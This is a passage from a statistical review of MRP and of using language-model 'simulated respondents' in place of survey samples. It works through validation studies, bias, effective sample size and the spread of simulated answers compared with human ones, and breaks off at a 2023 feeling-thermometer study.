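With 10 respondents, *w* is 40/140, or 0.29, and the estimate is 0.50 + 0.29 × (0.80 − 0.50), which is about 0.59. If 80 of 100 respondents say yes, *w* rises to 400/500 = 0.8 and the estimate to 0.74. A cell without respondents has a weight of zero, so its estimate is the prediction of 0.50.

Pooling roughly halves the uncertainty in the small cell's estimate, from a standard error of about 16 points for an average of 10 answers to a standard deviation of about 8 for the pooled estimate. Researchers don't have to choose the 0.01 by hand, because the multilevel model works out how much pooling to apply, as the documentation for the statistical software Stan explains. The model pools more if the cells in a survey lie close to their predictions.

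The disadvantage is bias. If 80% of the people in that cell would say yes, the pooled estimate from samples of 10 will average about 0.59, which is 21 points too low. Pooling therefore makes a small group with unusual opinions look more ordinary than it is.

Poststratification weights each cell's estimate by the cell's population. Suppose a district consists of two cells. The cell with the estimate of 0.59 contains 30,000 people, and another with an estimate of 0.40 contains 70,000. Support in the district is (30,000 × 0.59 + 70,000 × 0.40) / 100,000, or about 46%. The number of survey respondents in each cell affects how much its estimate is pooled, but not the population weights.

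### How MRP earned trust

Political scientists accepted MRP after testing it where they knew the answer, starting with elections. Gelman and Little compared their estimates from US pre-election polls with the results in each state. Park, Gelman and Bafumi did the same for 1988 and 1992 and found that the multilevel model outperformed the methods then common in political science. In *Predicting 2016 State Election Results with a National Tracking Poll and MRP*, Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer (2017) applied MRP to interviews conducted with 9,485 Americans before the 2016 presidential election. Their model picked the correct winner everywhere except Michigan. However, they published this after the election, and naming winners is easier than estimating percentages.

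Most policy questions never come to a vote, so researchers can't check their estimates against election results. Instead, they pool many surveys, treat opinion in the combined data as correct, and check how closely each method can reproduce it from a small subsample. Lax and Phillips (2009) used more than 100 surveys on same-sex marriage to compare MRP with disaggregation, which pools national surveys and averages the answers from each state. Both methods worked well with plenty of data, but MRP was better with smaller samples. Warshaw and Rodden (2010) then extended MRP from states to legislative districts, where a national survey reaches even fewer people.

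Testing on many questions also exposed failures. In 2013 Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton examined 89 issues and found, in Kim's summary, that MRP's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample. A researcher who tested only same-sex marriage, on which US states differed widely, could easily have missed this.

MRP can also correct samples that are far from representative. *High Frequency Polling* describes dividing such a sample into thousands of demographic cells and reweighting it to get accurate estimates for the whole population. This only works if people outside the sample answer like those in it who have the same traits. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, call this assumption transportability. It resembles the missing at random (MAR) assumption. Small violations matter a great deal in large samples. In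 their example, three million people from a population of 300 million take part in a survey, and the correlation between taking part and the answer is only 0.005. The unadjusted average is then about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

Transportability is a strong assumption even when the sample is real people. For simulated respondents, it would mean that a language model answers the same way as people with the traits in the persona, which is what a validation study needs to test.

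### Why cross-validation is not enough

A researcher who doesn't know the true answers might use cross-validation to compare models. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits a model to everyone except one respondent, predicts that person's answer, and repeats this for each respondent. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) tested whether a fast approximation of this method identifies the best MRP model. They simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people, so they knew the true answers. Cross-validation identified the best and worst models for the population figure but ranked those in between incorrectly. The best model also differed from one small area to another.

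Cross-validation scores predictions for individuals, while MRP reports averages, in which individual errors can cancel out. Suppose a population is half men and half women. Model A is ten points too high for men and ten points too low for women, while model B is five points too high for both. Model B is more accurate for individuals and for each sex, but its population average is five points too high, while model A's is exactly right. Kuh and colleagues also tried adding survey weights to the cross-validation score, but this did not fix the ranking.

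Researchers who propose simulated respondents for small groups can test them the way MRP was tested. They would take many questions with a known answer for every group, hide most of the data, and check the estimates at several sample sizes. They would also check whether the new method is more accurate than a simpler one, as was done for MRP with disaggregation.

Simulated respondents can cover a whole questionnaire, whereas ordinary MRP usually estimates one question at a time. *Multivariate MRP* (Goplerud and Auslen, 2025) extends MRP to several questions by treating each combination of answers, such as "Democrat and in favour", as a single category. However, the number of categories grows quickly with the number of questions, and ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations.

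### A tournament on Korean data

Kim's study follows most of these norms. It uses the Korea Media Panel Survey, an annual household survey whose 2024 wave provided 8,675 people for the analysis. Kim defined 14 groups by crossing sex with seven age bands, and sought to estimate what share of each group uses services such as YouTube, messaging apps or paid content subscriptions. The full survey's weighted percentages were taken as the truth. The study included eight services, but the main results cover the six that also appeared in the 2023 wave.

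The simulated answers came from an earlier study, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026). In mid-2026, Kim and Cho had Gemini 3.5 Flash and K-EXAONE-236B, a model from the Korean company LG, answer the survey's questions as Korean personas. Each model gave about 8,200 usable sets of answers for 2024, and the tournament used them only as group percentages.

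Kim drew samples of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 human respondents, 200 times each, and gave every method the same draws. Kim tested the methods on three tasks: estimating groups that were in the sample, estimating a group after removing all its members from the sample, and using 2024 data to estimate the 2025 percentages. Kim registered the design and predictions in August 2026, before the main run, though a pilot with samples of 100 had already informed the predictions.

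Under the registered decision rule, one method counts as better than another only if the central 95% of the differences across the 200 draws lies on one side of zero. The difference must also average at least one percentage point to count as practically meaningful. The rule is demanding because a method can be better on average and in nine draws out of ten without satisfying it.

The table shows the average error in percentage points for the ten methods, with samples of 50 and 800 people. The two rows for the simulated panel use K-EXAONE's answers.

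| Method | Group in sample | Group removed | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each group's answers | 13.0 / 4.7 | 13.7 / 12.1 | 12.6 / 5.1 |
| Same, reweighted by sex, age and education (raking) | 13.0 / 4.7 | 12.7 / 11.3 | 12.6 / 5.1 |
| Linear regression on age and sex | 10.6 / 7.3 | 12.1 / 9.0 | 11.0 / 8.3 |
| Pooling towards the overall average | 10.2 / 3.3 | 14.2 / 12.6 | 11.3 / 4.1 |
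| MRP | 8.8 / 3.0 | 11.1 / 4.6 | 9.7 / 3.8 |
| Previous survey, unchanged | 3.7 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 2.6 / 2.6 |
| Previous survey as a prior | 4.6 / 2.5 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| Simulated panel as a prior | 10.3 / 3.6 | 14.4 / 14.4 | 10.1 / 4.2 |
| Simulated panel with bias correction | 8.7 / 6.8 | 9.5 / 7.9 | 9.5 / 8.4 |
| Overall average for every group | 13.0 / 11.3 | 13.7 / 12.1 | 13.7 / 12.2 |

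When the sample included people from every group, MRP with 100 people was about as accurate as simple group averages from 384. Kim had predicted that the averages would match MRP's accuracy at between 200 and 400 people, but they were still less accurate with 800. The bias-corrected panel was as accurate as MRP with 50 people but improved very little with more. With 400 people, the simulation made the estimates worse, as the panel's error was 7.0 points, compared with 6.5 for simple averages of those people's answers.

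The previous survey, used unchanged, beat everything else at the two smallest sample sizes, but it had the advantage of 9,699 respondents. When Kim cut it to 800 people, its error rose to 5.6 points, compared with 3.0 for MRP with 800 people from the current year. Still, a researcher who already has last year's survey can use all of it for free, so it is a natural baseline, a simple method that a simulation must beat to be worth using.

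These results concern media use and may not hold for opinions. Use of these services varies strongly by age and sex, which suits an MRP model that contains only those two traits. Attitudes to abortion or immigration often depend more on religion or party, so a model this simple might do worse, although a simulated panel might too. The tournament also tested only the multilevel regression in MRP. The targets were the 14 groups themselves, so there was no need for poststratification, which combines group estimates using census counts.

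### Why the simulated panel failed as a prior

For groups missing from the survey sample, Kim's simulated panel lost to other methods more often than it beat them. Simulated answers seem most valuable for such groups, and Kim had predicted that they would beat both MRP and pooling towards the overall average. Of 40 comparisons, 10 favoured the simulated panel, 22 favoured the other methods and 8 were undecided. All ten wins were against pooling, which has no information about how a missing group differs from the rest.

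One way to use the panel was as a prior, a starting estimate that human answers then update. If the panel puts a group's usage rate at *p*₀ and *y* of the *n* people sampled from that group use the service, the updated estimate is

(*y* + *κp*₀) / (*n* + *κ*),

where *κ* is the number of human answers that the panel's figure counts for. Suppose the panel's figure is 70% and *κ* is 20. If 4 of 10 people in the group use the service, the estimate is (4 + 14)/30, or 60%. If the sample contains nobody from the group, *y* and *n* are both zero and the estimate is 70%, whatever the value of *κ* and however many people from other groups take part.

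The error for missing groups was therefore 14.4 points with both 50 and 800 people, worse than assigning every group the overall average. Using the previous survey as a prior had the same flaw, but it did little harm because that survey was only 3.7 points off. MRP's error for missing groups fell from 11.1 to 4.6 points because it used data from the other groups. When women in their sixties were missing, for instance, men in their sixties still provided information about that age band.

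The prior's one advantage was a smaller maximum error. With samples of 50 or 100, its worst estimate for a missing group was off by about 42 points, compared with about 50 for MRP's. A researcher who cares more about avoiding very large errors than about a low average error might therefore prefer the prior, though an error of either size would make the estimate useless.

### When a bias correction helped

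Kim's other registered approach measured the panel's error and subtracted it, a simple form of rectification. It compares the panel's answers with human answers for each group in the sample, fits a straight line relating the error to age, and subtracts the line's value from the panel's figure for every group. If the panel is 20 points too high for people in their twenties and 10 points too high for people in their sixties, the method subtracts about 15 points for people in their forties, even if the sample includes nobody that age.

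This cut the error for missing groups to 9.5 points with a sample of 50, compared with 14.4 for the same panel used as a prior. It beat MRP by 1.6 points on average and on 92.5% of the draws, but not consistently enough to satisfy the registered rule. The two methods were about equal with 100 people, and MRP was clearly better from 400 onwards.

A correction also adds error, because it relies on a small human sample. When Kim applied the same correction to the previous survey, the error for missing groups rose from 3.7 to 5.6 points with a sample of 100 people, and fell to 3.3 only with 800. The previous survey had little bias to remove, so the noise from a small sample outweighed the benefit. The simulated panel's raw error was about 14 points, so even a rough correction was worthwhile.

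The straight line can correct only errors that rise or fall steadily with age. More human answers make the line more precise, but they cannot remove errors that follow some other pattern. This is a serious limitation for opinion surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a test of digital twins at Pew Research Center that found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults, which a correction based on age alone would miss.

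### The panel as an extra predictor

After the registered analysis, Kim built a hybrid that puts the panel's figures inside the MRP model:

logit(*p*ⱼ) = *α* + *β* × sexⱼ + *u*[age] + *γ*(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

Here *s*ⱼ is the panel's figure for group *j* on the logit scale, and *s̄* is its average across groups. The model estimates *γ* from the groups in the sample. If the panel's pattern is unrelated to people's answers, *γ* should be close to zero, which makes the hybrid almost the same as ordinary MRP.

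The panel can help in this role even when its percentages are wrong. Suppose it estimates that 95% of people in their twenties and 70% of people in their sixties use a service, when the true figures are 80% and 40%. Both estimates are too high, but they correctly show that younger people use the service much more. The regression uses the sampled groups to estimate how the panel's differences between groups relate to the real ones, then applies that relationship to the missing group.

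With a sample of 50 people, adding the Gemini panel as a predictor reduced MRP's error for missing groups from 11.1 to 8.3 points. The reduction was 2.1 points with 100 people and 0.9 with 800. For groups in the sample, the improvement met the decision rule only with 50 people, so the panel helped most where human data were scarcest. K-EXAONE's panel reduced the error by less than a point in every case. But it had done slightly better than Gemini's when Kim used a bias correction, so a researcher cannot choose a model for one role by testing it in the other.

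Some of this gain may come from comparing the hybrids with a weak MRP model. Kim's registered MRP model treated the seven age bands as unrelated categories, although people in their thirties probably resemble people in their forties more than people in their seventies. A stronger version accounted for the order of the age bands and allowed differences between the sexes to vary with age. It reduced the error for missing groups to 9.9 points with 50 people. The Gemini hybrid's error was still 1.5 points lower, and it kept a smaller advantage up to 400 people. The K-EXAONE hybrid had no advantage over the stronger version.

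The hybrid is the most promising use of simulated respondents in the study. It still needs testing on new data, because Kim designed it after seeing how the registered methods performed, and it worked well with only one of two language models.

### The teenagers who were all nineteen

One of the panel's errors came from its source of personas, not from how well a language model imitates people. The survey's youngest age band ran from 10 to 19, but Kim and Cho took their personas from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a collection of about a million invented people published by Nvidia, which contains nobody under 19. Every simulated "teen" was therefore 19, compared with only 15.5% of the real ones.

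K-EXAONE's figures for this group differed by an average of 7.5 points from those for real nineteen-year-olds, 11.8 points from those for the whole age band, and 12.9 points from those for people aged 18 and under. The 7.5-point figure is rough because the survey included only 75 nineteen-year-olds, but the order of the three gaps suggests that much of the error came from simulating the wrong people.

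Weighting cannot fix this, because there are no younger personas to give more weight to. A researcher can either redraw the age bands to match the persona collection or leave the group out. When Kim left out teenagers of both sexes, the bias-corrected panel beat the registered MRP model by 2.5 points for missing groups with a sample of 50, which did satisfy the decision rule. Its advantage over the stronger MRP model was only 1.0 point, which did not satisfy the rule.

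Gaps like this are easy to overlook because collections of personas can look representative. Nvidia samples the age, sex, education and region of its personas to match official statistics, and a language model then writes their life stories. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that most criticism of simulated respondents concerns their answers, but errors in the mix of personas arise before any model answers a question. These errors are also easier to find. Kim and Cho could have discovered the missing teenagers before simulating anyone by comparing the collection's documentation with the survey's target population, but Kim noticed the consequences for the tournament only after registering it.

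### Intervals that were too narrow

MRP was more accurate, but its intervals were also unreliable. When the sample included every group, coverage was 86% with 50 people and 82% with 800, both below the 90% that van Buuren treats as the minimum for imputation. For the following year's percentages, coverage fell from 69% to 52% as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed while the model's bias remained.

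The misses were concentrated in groups where almost everyone or almost no one used a service. In the quarter of cases closest to 0% or 100%, MRP's coverage was only 68%. Part of the shortfall may be because Kim fit the MRP model to unweighted answers but scored it against weighted percentages, and the weighted and unweighted percentages differ by two points on average. A more elaborate model might do better.

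When every group was in the sample, using the simulated panel as a prior gave coverage of 85% to 91% with K-EXAONE but only 62% to 79% with Gemini. The two panels' average errors were much closer, so the choice of language model affected the intervals far more than the estimates. Adding the panel to MRP as a predictor still left coverage too low, at 80% to 89%. A researcher who publishes estimates for small groups should therefore check coverage for MRP as well as for simulations.

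### Applying MRP to simulated answers

Kim used human answers in every method. A cheaper approach is to run MRP on the simulated answers themselves and hope that modelling and weighting remove their errors. Andrew Gordon and colleagues at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, tried this in 2026. They surveyed 996 US adults about politics and consumer topics, simulated the same people with a language model, and applied the same MRP procedure to both sets of answers.

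According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating each person from a demographic persona was about three times as inaccurate as asking the model for the overall distribution of answers. The personas tended to give the stereotypical answer for their group. Adding transcripts of interviews with the real participants improved accuracy, but did not make the personas more accurate than the single request for a distribution. Asking for a probability for each answer option, instead of one forced choice per persona, reduced the error by 35% to 48%. Multilevel regression and poststratification could not remove the remaining error, and no method was as accurate as a second human sample.

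Poststratification corrects the mix of people but doesn't change the estimates within cells. If 60% of every group favours a policy and the model gives every persona the most common answer, simulated support is 100% in every cell, so the overall estimate is 100% whatever the weights.

Partial pooling doesn't help either, because the multilevel model treats simulated answers as if they came from people. In the earlier example, the model would give the average of a cell with 1,000 simulated answers a weight of 4,000/4,100, or 98%, so nearly all of the cell's bias would remain. Stronger pooling would only pull the cell's estimate towards predictions based on other simulated answers. The procedure can't estimate the gap between simulated and human opinion unless the researcher adds human answers.

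A poor simulation can still do well on an easier test, such as identifying the majority view. In the same example, a model that puts support at 100% when it is really 60% gets the majority view right. Gordon's team found that the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at identifying the most popular one.

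## How closely do simulated samples match population percentages?

The best simulated samples have come within about two percentage points of human surveys on questions that pollsters ask often, such as whether Americans approve of President Trump. On less familiar questions, they often miss by five to fifteen points, and simulating more people does not reduce the error. Much of the evidence comes from Verasight, a US company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in simulations doing badly. But its reports include the prompts, so outsiders can judge whether the simulations were set up fairly.

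### Verasight's tests

Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, tested ordinary personas on a wide range of subjects. Around the end of 2025, Verasight asked 2,000 US adults questions suggested by pollsters and market researchers. GPT-5.2 then answered as each adult, using a persona that included party and 2024 vote. On the 52 single-answer questions, its percentages differed from the adults' by an average of 14.5 points per answer option, with averages of 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care.

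These errors are large relative to the human percentages. The 52 questions had 305 options, so the average option attracted about 17% of the human answers. Predicting 0% for every option, which is not a possible result, would have been off by about 17 points on average. The model did even worse when people could tick several answers, and it never chose an option that 40% of people had ticked.

For Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the aim was to build the strongest simulation they could. Their system, THESEUS, works as follows:

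1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large census survey, and add information about the area where each one lives.
2. Use about 15,000 Verasight interviews from May 2025 to March 2026 to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main news source.
3. Ask GPT-5.4 how likely this person would be to give each possible answer to 16 questions.
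4. Weight the results to match census figures and the political attitudes in the human interviews.

Verasight calls the results digital twins, but each one combines a stranger's census record with attitudes predicted from other people, so they are really detailed personas. The researchers compared the simulated percentages with the real answers in the interviews. The average error was 6.6 points per answer option, and it varied greatly between questions, as these 11 of the 16 show:

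| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 4.1 |
| Spending on military operations in Iran | 4.6 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Voting for a new party | 10.1 |
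| Taxes, spending and the deficit | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

As a benchmark, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people from the real interviews and measured how far these samples differed from the full data. They describe THESEUS as close to that level on the first two questions. That description is slightly generous, because if three answers have true shares of 40%, 55% and 5%, a simple random sample of 1,000 is off by only about one point per option. An error of about two points is typical of a random sample of 200 to 400 people, and an error of 6.6 points is typical of a sample of about 25.

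THESEUS also used information that a user might not be able to supply. The 15,000 interviews would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel. The prompt specified how many "Don't know" answers to expect on different kinds of question, and it listed DC statehood, budget trade-offs and deportation as subjects on which many people have no opinion. The errors on those three subjects were still between 8.8 and 11 points.

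The researchers attribute 3.6 points of the 6.6-point overall error to the predicted attitudes and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. But average errors add up this way only if they always point in the same direction. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add up instead, and the language model's part is about 5.5 points (6.6² − 3.6² ≈ 5.5²). Better predictions of party and ideology might therefore help less than the researchers' figures suggest.

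### Pew's test and more favourable results

Pew Research Center's report of 30 September 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, similarly concludes that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly (Smith, 2026). The simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. The second error distorts the overall percentages even when the simulation identifies the majority view correctly.

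Pew does not share Verasight's commercial interest, although it objects to simulated opinion on principle. Its findings differ from Verasight's in one respect. Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated group differences, while THESEUS pulled both Democrats and Republicans towards an even split. A correction that worked for one simulator could therefore make another less accurate.

The more favourable results tend to come from easier tasks than matching a percentage, such as ranking products. The online table of studies *synthetic respondents* lists a 2025 test in which simulated consumers ranked personal care products with 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same questions twice. However, the simulated answers were too narrowly spread to measure how much people liked each product.

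Companies that sell simulations have the opposite incentive to Verasight's, and they can choose which questions to publish. A company that got THESEUS's results on all 16 questions and advertised only the best two could truthfully report an error of about two points. Results from either side are more convincing when the researchers fix the list of questions beforehand and report the results for all of them.

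### What 10,000 simulated respondents are worth

THESEUS's average error was 6.8 points with 500 simulated people and 6.7 with 5,000, so nearly all of it was bias.

A short calculation shows how little a large simulated sample can be worth. A random sample of *n* people with no bias has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*, where σ² is about 0.25 when opinion is evenly divided. Setting this equal to σ²/*M* + *b*², the expected squared error of *M* simulated answers with a bias of *b*, gives

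*n* = σ² / (σ²/*M* + *b*²).

With 10,000 simulated answers and a bias of five percentage points, the effective sample size is 0.25 / (0.000025 + 0.0025), or about 99. The simulated sample is about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people. Its nominal margin of error is plus or minus one point, but the margin for a random sample of 100 people is almost ten points.

The table gives the equivalent number of randomly sampled people for other biases.

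| Bias | 1,000 simulated | 10,000 simulated | Unlimited simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 714 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 points | 385 | 588 | 625 |
| 3 points | 217 | 270 | 278 |
| 5 points | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 10 points | 24 | 25 | 25 |

The last column shows σ²/*b*², the largest number of human answers that simulated answers can match, however many are generated. Halving the bias quadruples this limit, so a researcher should spend any spare money on reducing the bias. That is difficult without human answers, because the bias is unknown.

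In THESEUS, asking the model to reason about the persona before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. By the same formula, this raised the limit from about 39 people to 56. Combining GPT with Claude left the error almost unchanged, which suggests that the two models share many of their biases.

### Why familiar questions prove little

Pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, many of which are probably in language models' training data. A model can then reproduce roughly the right percentage without predicting how people with particular traits would answer. This problem, called training-data contamination, makes the method look more accurate in a validation study than it would be on a new question.

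In Verasight's first test, in 2025, GPT-4o mini simulated 1,500 survey respondents. The simulated sample was about four points off on Trump's approval. When asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, a question with little polling history, the model put the wrong side ahead and gave almost no "Don't know" answers. Errors for small subgroups reached 30 points.

The recency of an event explains only part of the error. The strike in Venezuela happened after GPT-5.4's training, which may account for the 12.8-point error on that question. But THESEUS was only 4.6 points off on Iran, another recent event, probably because opinions about it follow party lines more closely than awareness of the news does. The error on statehood for Washington, D.C., was 8.8 points, even though it is an old issue. To match the population, a model must have learned either the published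 percentage or how opinion on the subject relates to the persona's traits.

Internet access makes contamination worse because the model can look up polls. In October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm's numbers had already appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races. These answers were ordinary replies to voters' questions, not simulated samples, but they show that a model's estimate of public opinion can depend directly on published polls, including false ones.

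To avoid testing a model on answers it has already seen, researchers should use human answers collected after its training data ends and turn off web access. They should also record the simulated percentages before anyone sees the human ones, as Bafna's team did in Baltimore. Pew analysed "timely and topical" questions separately from the rest for its September report.

A recent survey is not an adequate test of a model if earlier surveys asked the same question. Suppose 62% of people supported a policy in each of the last five years and 61% support it now. A model that reproduces the earlier results will be about one point off, which is no better than copying last year's figure.

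This is why a validation study needs a simple baseline. One way to express the comparison is a skill score:

skill = 1 − (simulation's average error / baseline's average error).

A simulation's skill is 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error of a baseline, such as last year's survey. If the simulation is off by 2.0 points and last year's survey by 1.5, the skill is −0.33, and anyone who has last year's survey would do better to use it. If opinion has shifted and last year's survey is off by 6 points, the same simulation has a skill of 0.67. A good test therefore includes questions on which opinion has changed or that nobody has asked before.

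### Fourteen Senate races

Forecasting an election tests a language model against a true result that it cannot have memorised. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a test on 14 competitive races. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a population model matched to the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 party identification figures. GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the November election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

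| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses extra weight. An error in the margin, the gap between the two candidates, is twice the error in either candidate's share of the two-party vote. The simulation's typical error was therefore about 4.2 points in a candidate's share, compared with 3.2 for the polls.

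Part of the difference comes from the simulation's stronger lean towards Republicans. Mean squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variance around it. Without the lean, the remaining error is about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, so the two were closer at telling strong Democratic states from weak ones than they were in overall error. Fourteen races are also a small sample, especially because they tend to swing together, and the simulation and the polls differed by only one race in how many winners they predicted correctly.

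The polls' advantage is still notable because elections are unusually well suited to simulation. Party and past vote predict most people's choices, and the personas reflected the 2024 results in each state. The model had not seen the outcome, although it may have seen early polls. The most informative baseline would be each state's 2024 margin, with every state shifted by the same amount to match the national polls, because that uses much of the same information without a language model.

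### Comparison with a trained model

The natural baseline for predictions about individuals is a statistical model that learns from other people's answers to the same question. Ku and colleagues compared simulated respondents with this baseline, using the Taiwanese election study conducted after the January 2024 vote. They counted how often each method chose a person's exact answer across 14 questions.

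| Method | Information about the person | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | None | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression | Demographics | 47.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | Demographics and 28 answers | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | Demographics and 28 answers | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Demographics and 28 answers | 52.1% |
| Random forest | Demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% |

A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (200 in this case), beat the best language model by about six points, but it had been trained on roughly 960 people's answers to the same questions it was predicting. A language model that comes this close without such training could be useful for questions people haven't been surveyed on. The gap varied by subject. The language models averaged 67% and the random forest 66% on which party would best improve welfare. The language models averaged 23% and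 the random forest 56% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, which people answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

Always choosing the most common answer comes within six points of the best language model's accuracy. Readers could not tell this from a study that reported only "52% accuracy". The near-identical result for logistic regression also suggests that demographics alone are weak predictors of an individual's opinions, at least on these questions, so personas that contain only demographics give a model little basis for predicting answers.

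The researchers put the population's distribution of answers in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't test whether language models can estimate those percentages on their own. Someone simulating a new question wouldn't have this information, and accuracy might well be lower.

### Human polls also miss by more than their margins

Supporters of simulation can fairly reply that human polls have biases of their own, which the published margin of error leaves out. In the 2026 midterms, for example, House polls over the last three weeks gave the Democrats an average lead of about 9 points, when they were on course to win by about 14 (Morris, 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*). Chance cannot explain this five-point miss. The margin of error on the lead is usually about six points for a single poll of 1,000 people, but it should be only about 1.4 points for an average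 of 20 such polls.

*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) compared polling averages with the results of 27 Senate and governor races and the overall House vote. The polls captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) found that pollsters' average errors in the margin across six close Senate races ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. Verasight has advertised that national polls using its data came within about two points of the House result.

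Low participation is one likely source of bias. In a Pew survey of August 2026, 92% of the panel members invited responded, but the response rate was only 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had since left it. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the 5,166 respondents, which covers only sampling error. If the 3% hold different views from other people with the same traits, the true error is larger, as it is for a simulation.

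Some people who take surveys do not try to answer truthfully. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a November 2024 survey of 11,114 US adults that anyone could volunteer for. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social network that Pew had invented. Eighteen per cent failed at least one of four trap questions like these.

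Pew's attempts to screen out bogus respondents had mixed results. Before any screening, 7% of respondents said yes to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions. Dropping those who failed a trap question cut this to 1%. Keeping only people whom Pew could match to a list of registered voters raised it to 12%, because many honest respondents had declined to give their names. All three screening methods Pew tried also made the survey overstate Democratic support in the 2024 election slightly more. Panels that recruit people offline by random sampling largely avoid bogus respondents, though nonresponse is still a problem.

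These problems weaken the case for human surveys, but human surveys can still be more accurate than simulations. A poll that misses the lead by five points misses each party's share by about 2.5 points. By the earlier formula, a poll of 1,000 people with a 2.5-point bias is about as accurate as a random sample of 290. That is far fewer than 1,000, but about three times the equivalent sample size for 10,000 simulated answers with a five-point bias. A volunteer survey that also had a five-point bias would not have this advantage.

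Judging human surveys by election results may also exaggerate their error on opinion questions. Morris attributes most of the 2026 miss to pollsters' assumptions about who would vote, since the people they reached looked politically representative. A survey of what all adults think about a policy doesn't need to predict turnout.

### A fair comparison

A fair test compares a simulation's total error with the total error of the survey a researcher would otherwise run, on the same questions and for the same population. A stated margin of error leaves out bias, so comparing the stated margin of either the simulation or the survey with the total error of the other favors the one judged by its margin.

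The human survey used as the benchmark contains sampling error, which makes a simulation look less accurate than it is. Suppose a simulation's percentages typically differ by 3 points from those in a random sample of 1,000 people. The sample's own standard error is about 1.6 points, so the simulation's typical error is about 2.5 points (3² − 1.6² ≈ 2.5²). This subtraction does not remove bias in the benchmark. If the model was trained on polls with the same bias, the simulation will match the benchmark more closely than either matches the public.

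Researchers can allow for this by asking several independent human samples the same questions as the simulation. Pew Research Center (2023) used a similar design to check human surveys, giving the same questionnaire to three panels recruited by random sampling and three sets of volunteers. If a simulation differs from each human sample no more than the human samples differ from one another, a researcher could reasonably treat it as one more survey of similar quality.

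Verasight's price for 15,000 interviews is about $4.50 each, so 100 interviews would cost about $450. A simulation with a five-point bias therefore replaces a few hundred dollars' worth of human answers, however many people it simulates. This estimate is rough because a small survey would probably cost more per person and Verasight's panel is not a perfect random sample.

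## Do simulated answers vary as much as human ones?

Simulated answers usually vary much less than human ones. When GPT-5.4 answered 27 questions in the roles of 2,012 Singaporeans, the standard deviation of its answers (how far they typically lie from their average) was only about 24% of the human figure. A simulation can therefore get an average roughly right and still make a divided public look almost unanimous. Several techniques increase the variation, but some add variation that has little to do with real differences between people.

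### Three kinds of spread

Researchers use "variation" for three quantities, and each has its own standard:

- The spread among people is how much respondents differ from one another. The simulated SD should match that of a human sample, both overall and within groups.
- The spread between runs is how much the answer changes when a researcher repeats the same prompt. If the persona describes a type of person, the answers should vary as much as those of real people with the same traits. A digital twin's answers should vary only as much as that one person's would if an interviewer asked again.
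- The uncertainty of an estimate is how far a published figure may be from the truth. The standard here is coverage of about 95%.

If 60% of retired women favour a policy, fifty runs of a "retired woman" persona should produce about 30 answers in favour and 20 against. That split shows how much retired women disagree, but not how certain we can be of the 60% figure, so Rubin's rules cannot turn the spread between runs into a valid interval.

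### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometers

In 2023, political scientists ran the first large test of variation. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the traits of 7,530 people who had taken part in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, including their party and ideology. The model rated 16 groups, such as Muslims, conservatives and the Democratic Party, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). It did this 30 times as each person, producing 3.6 million ratings.

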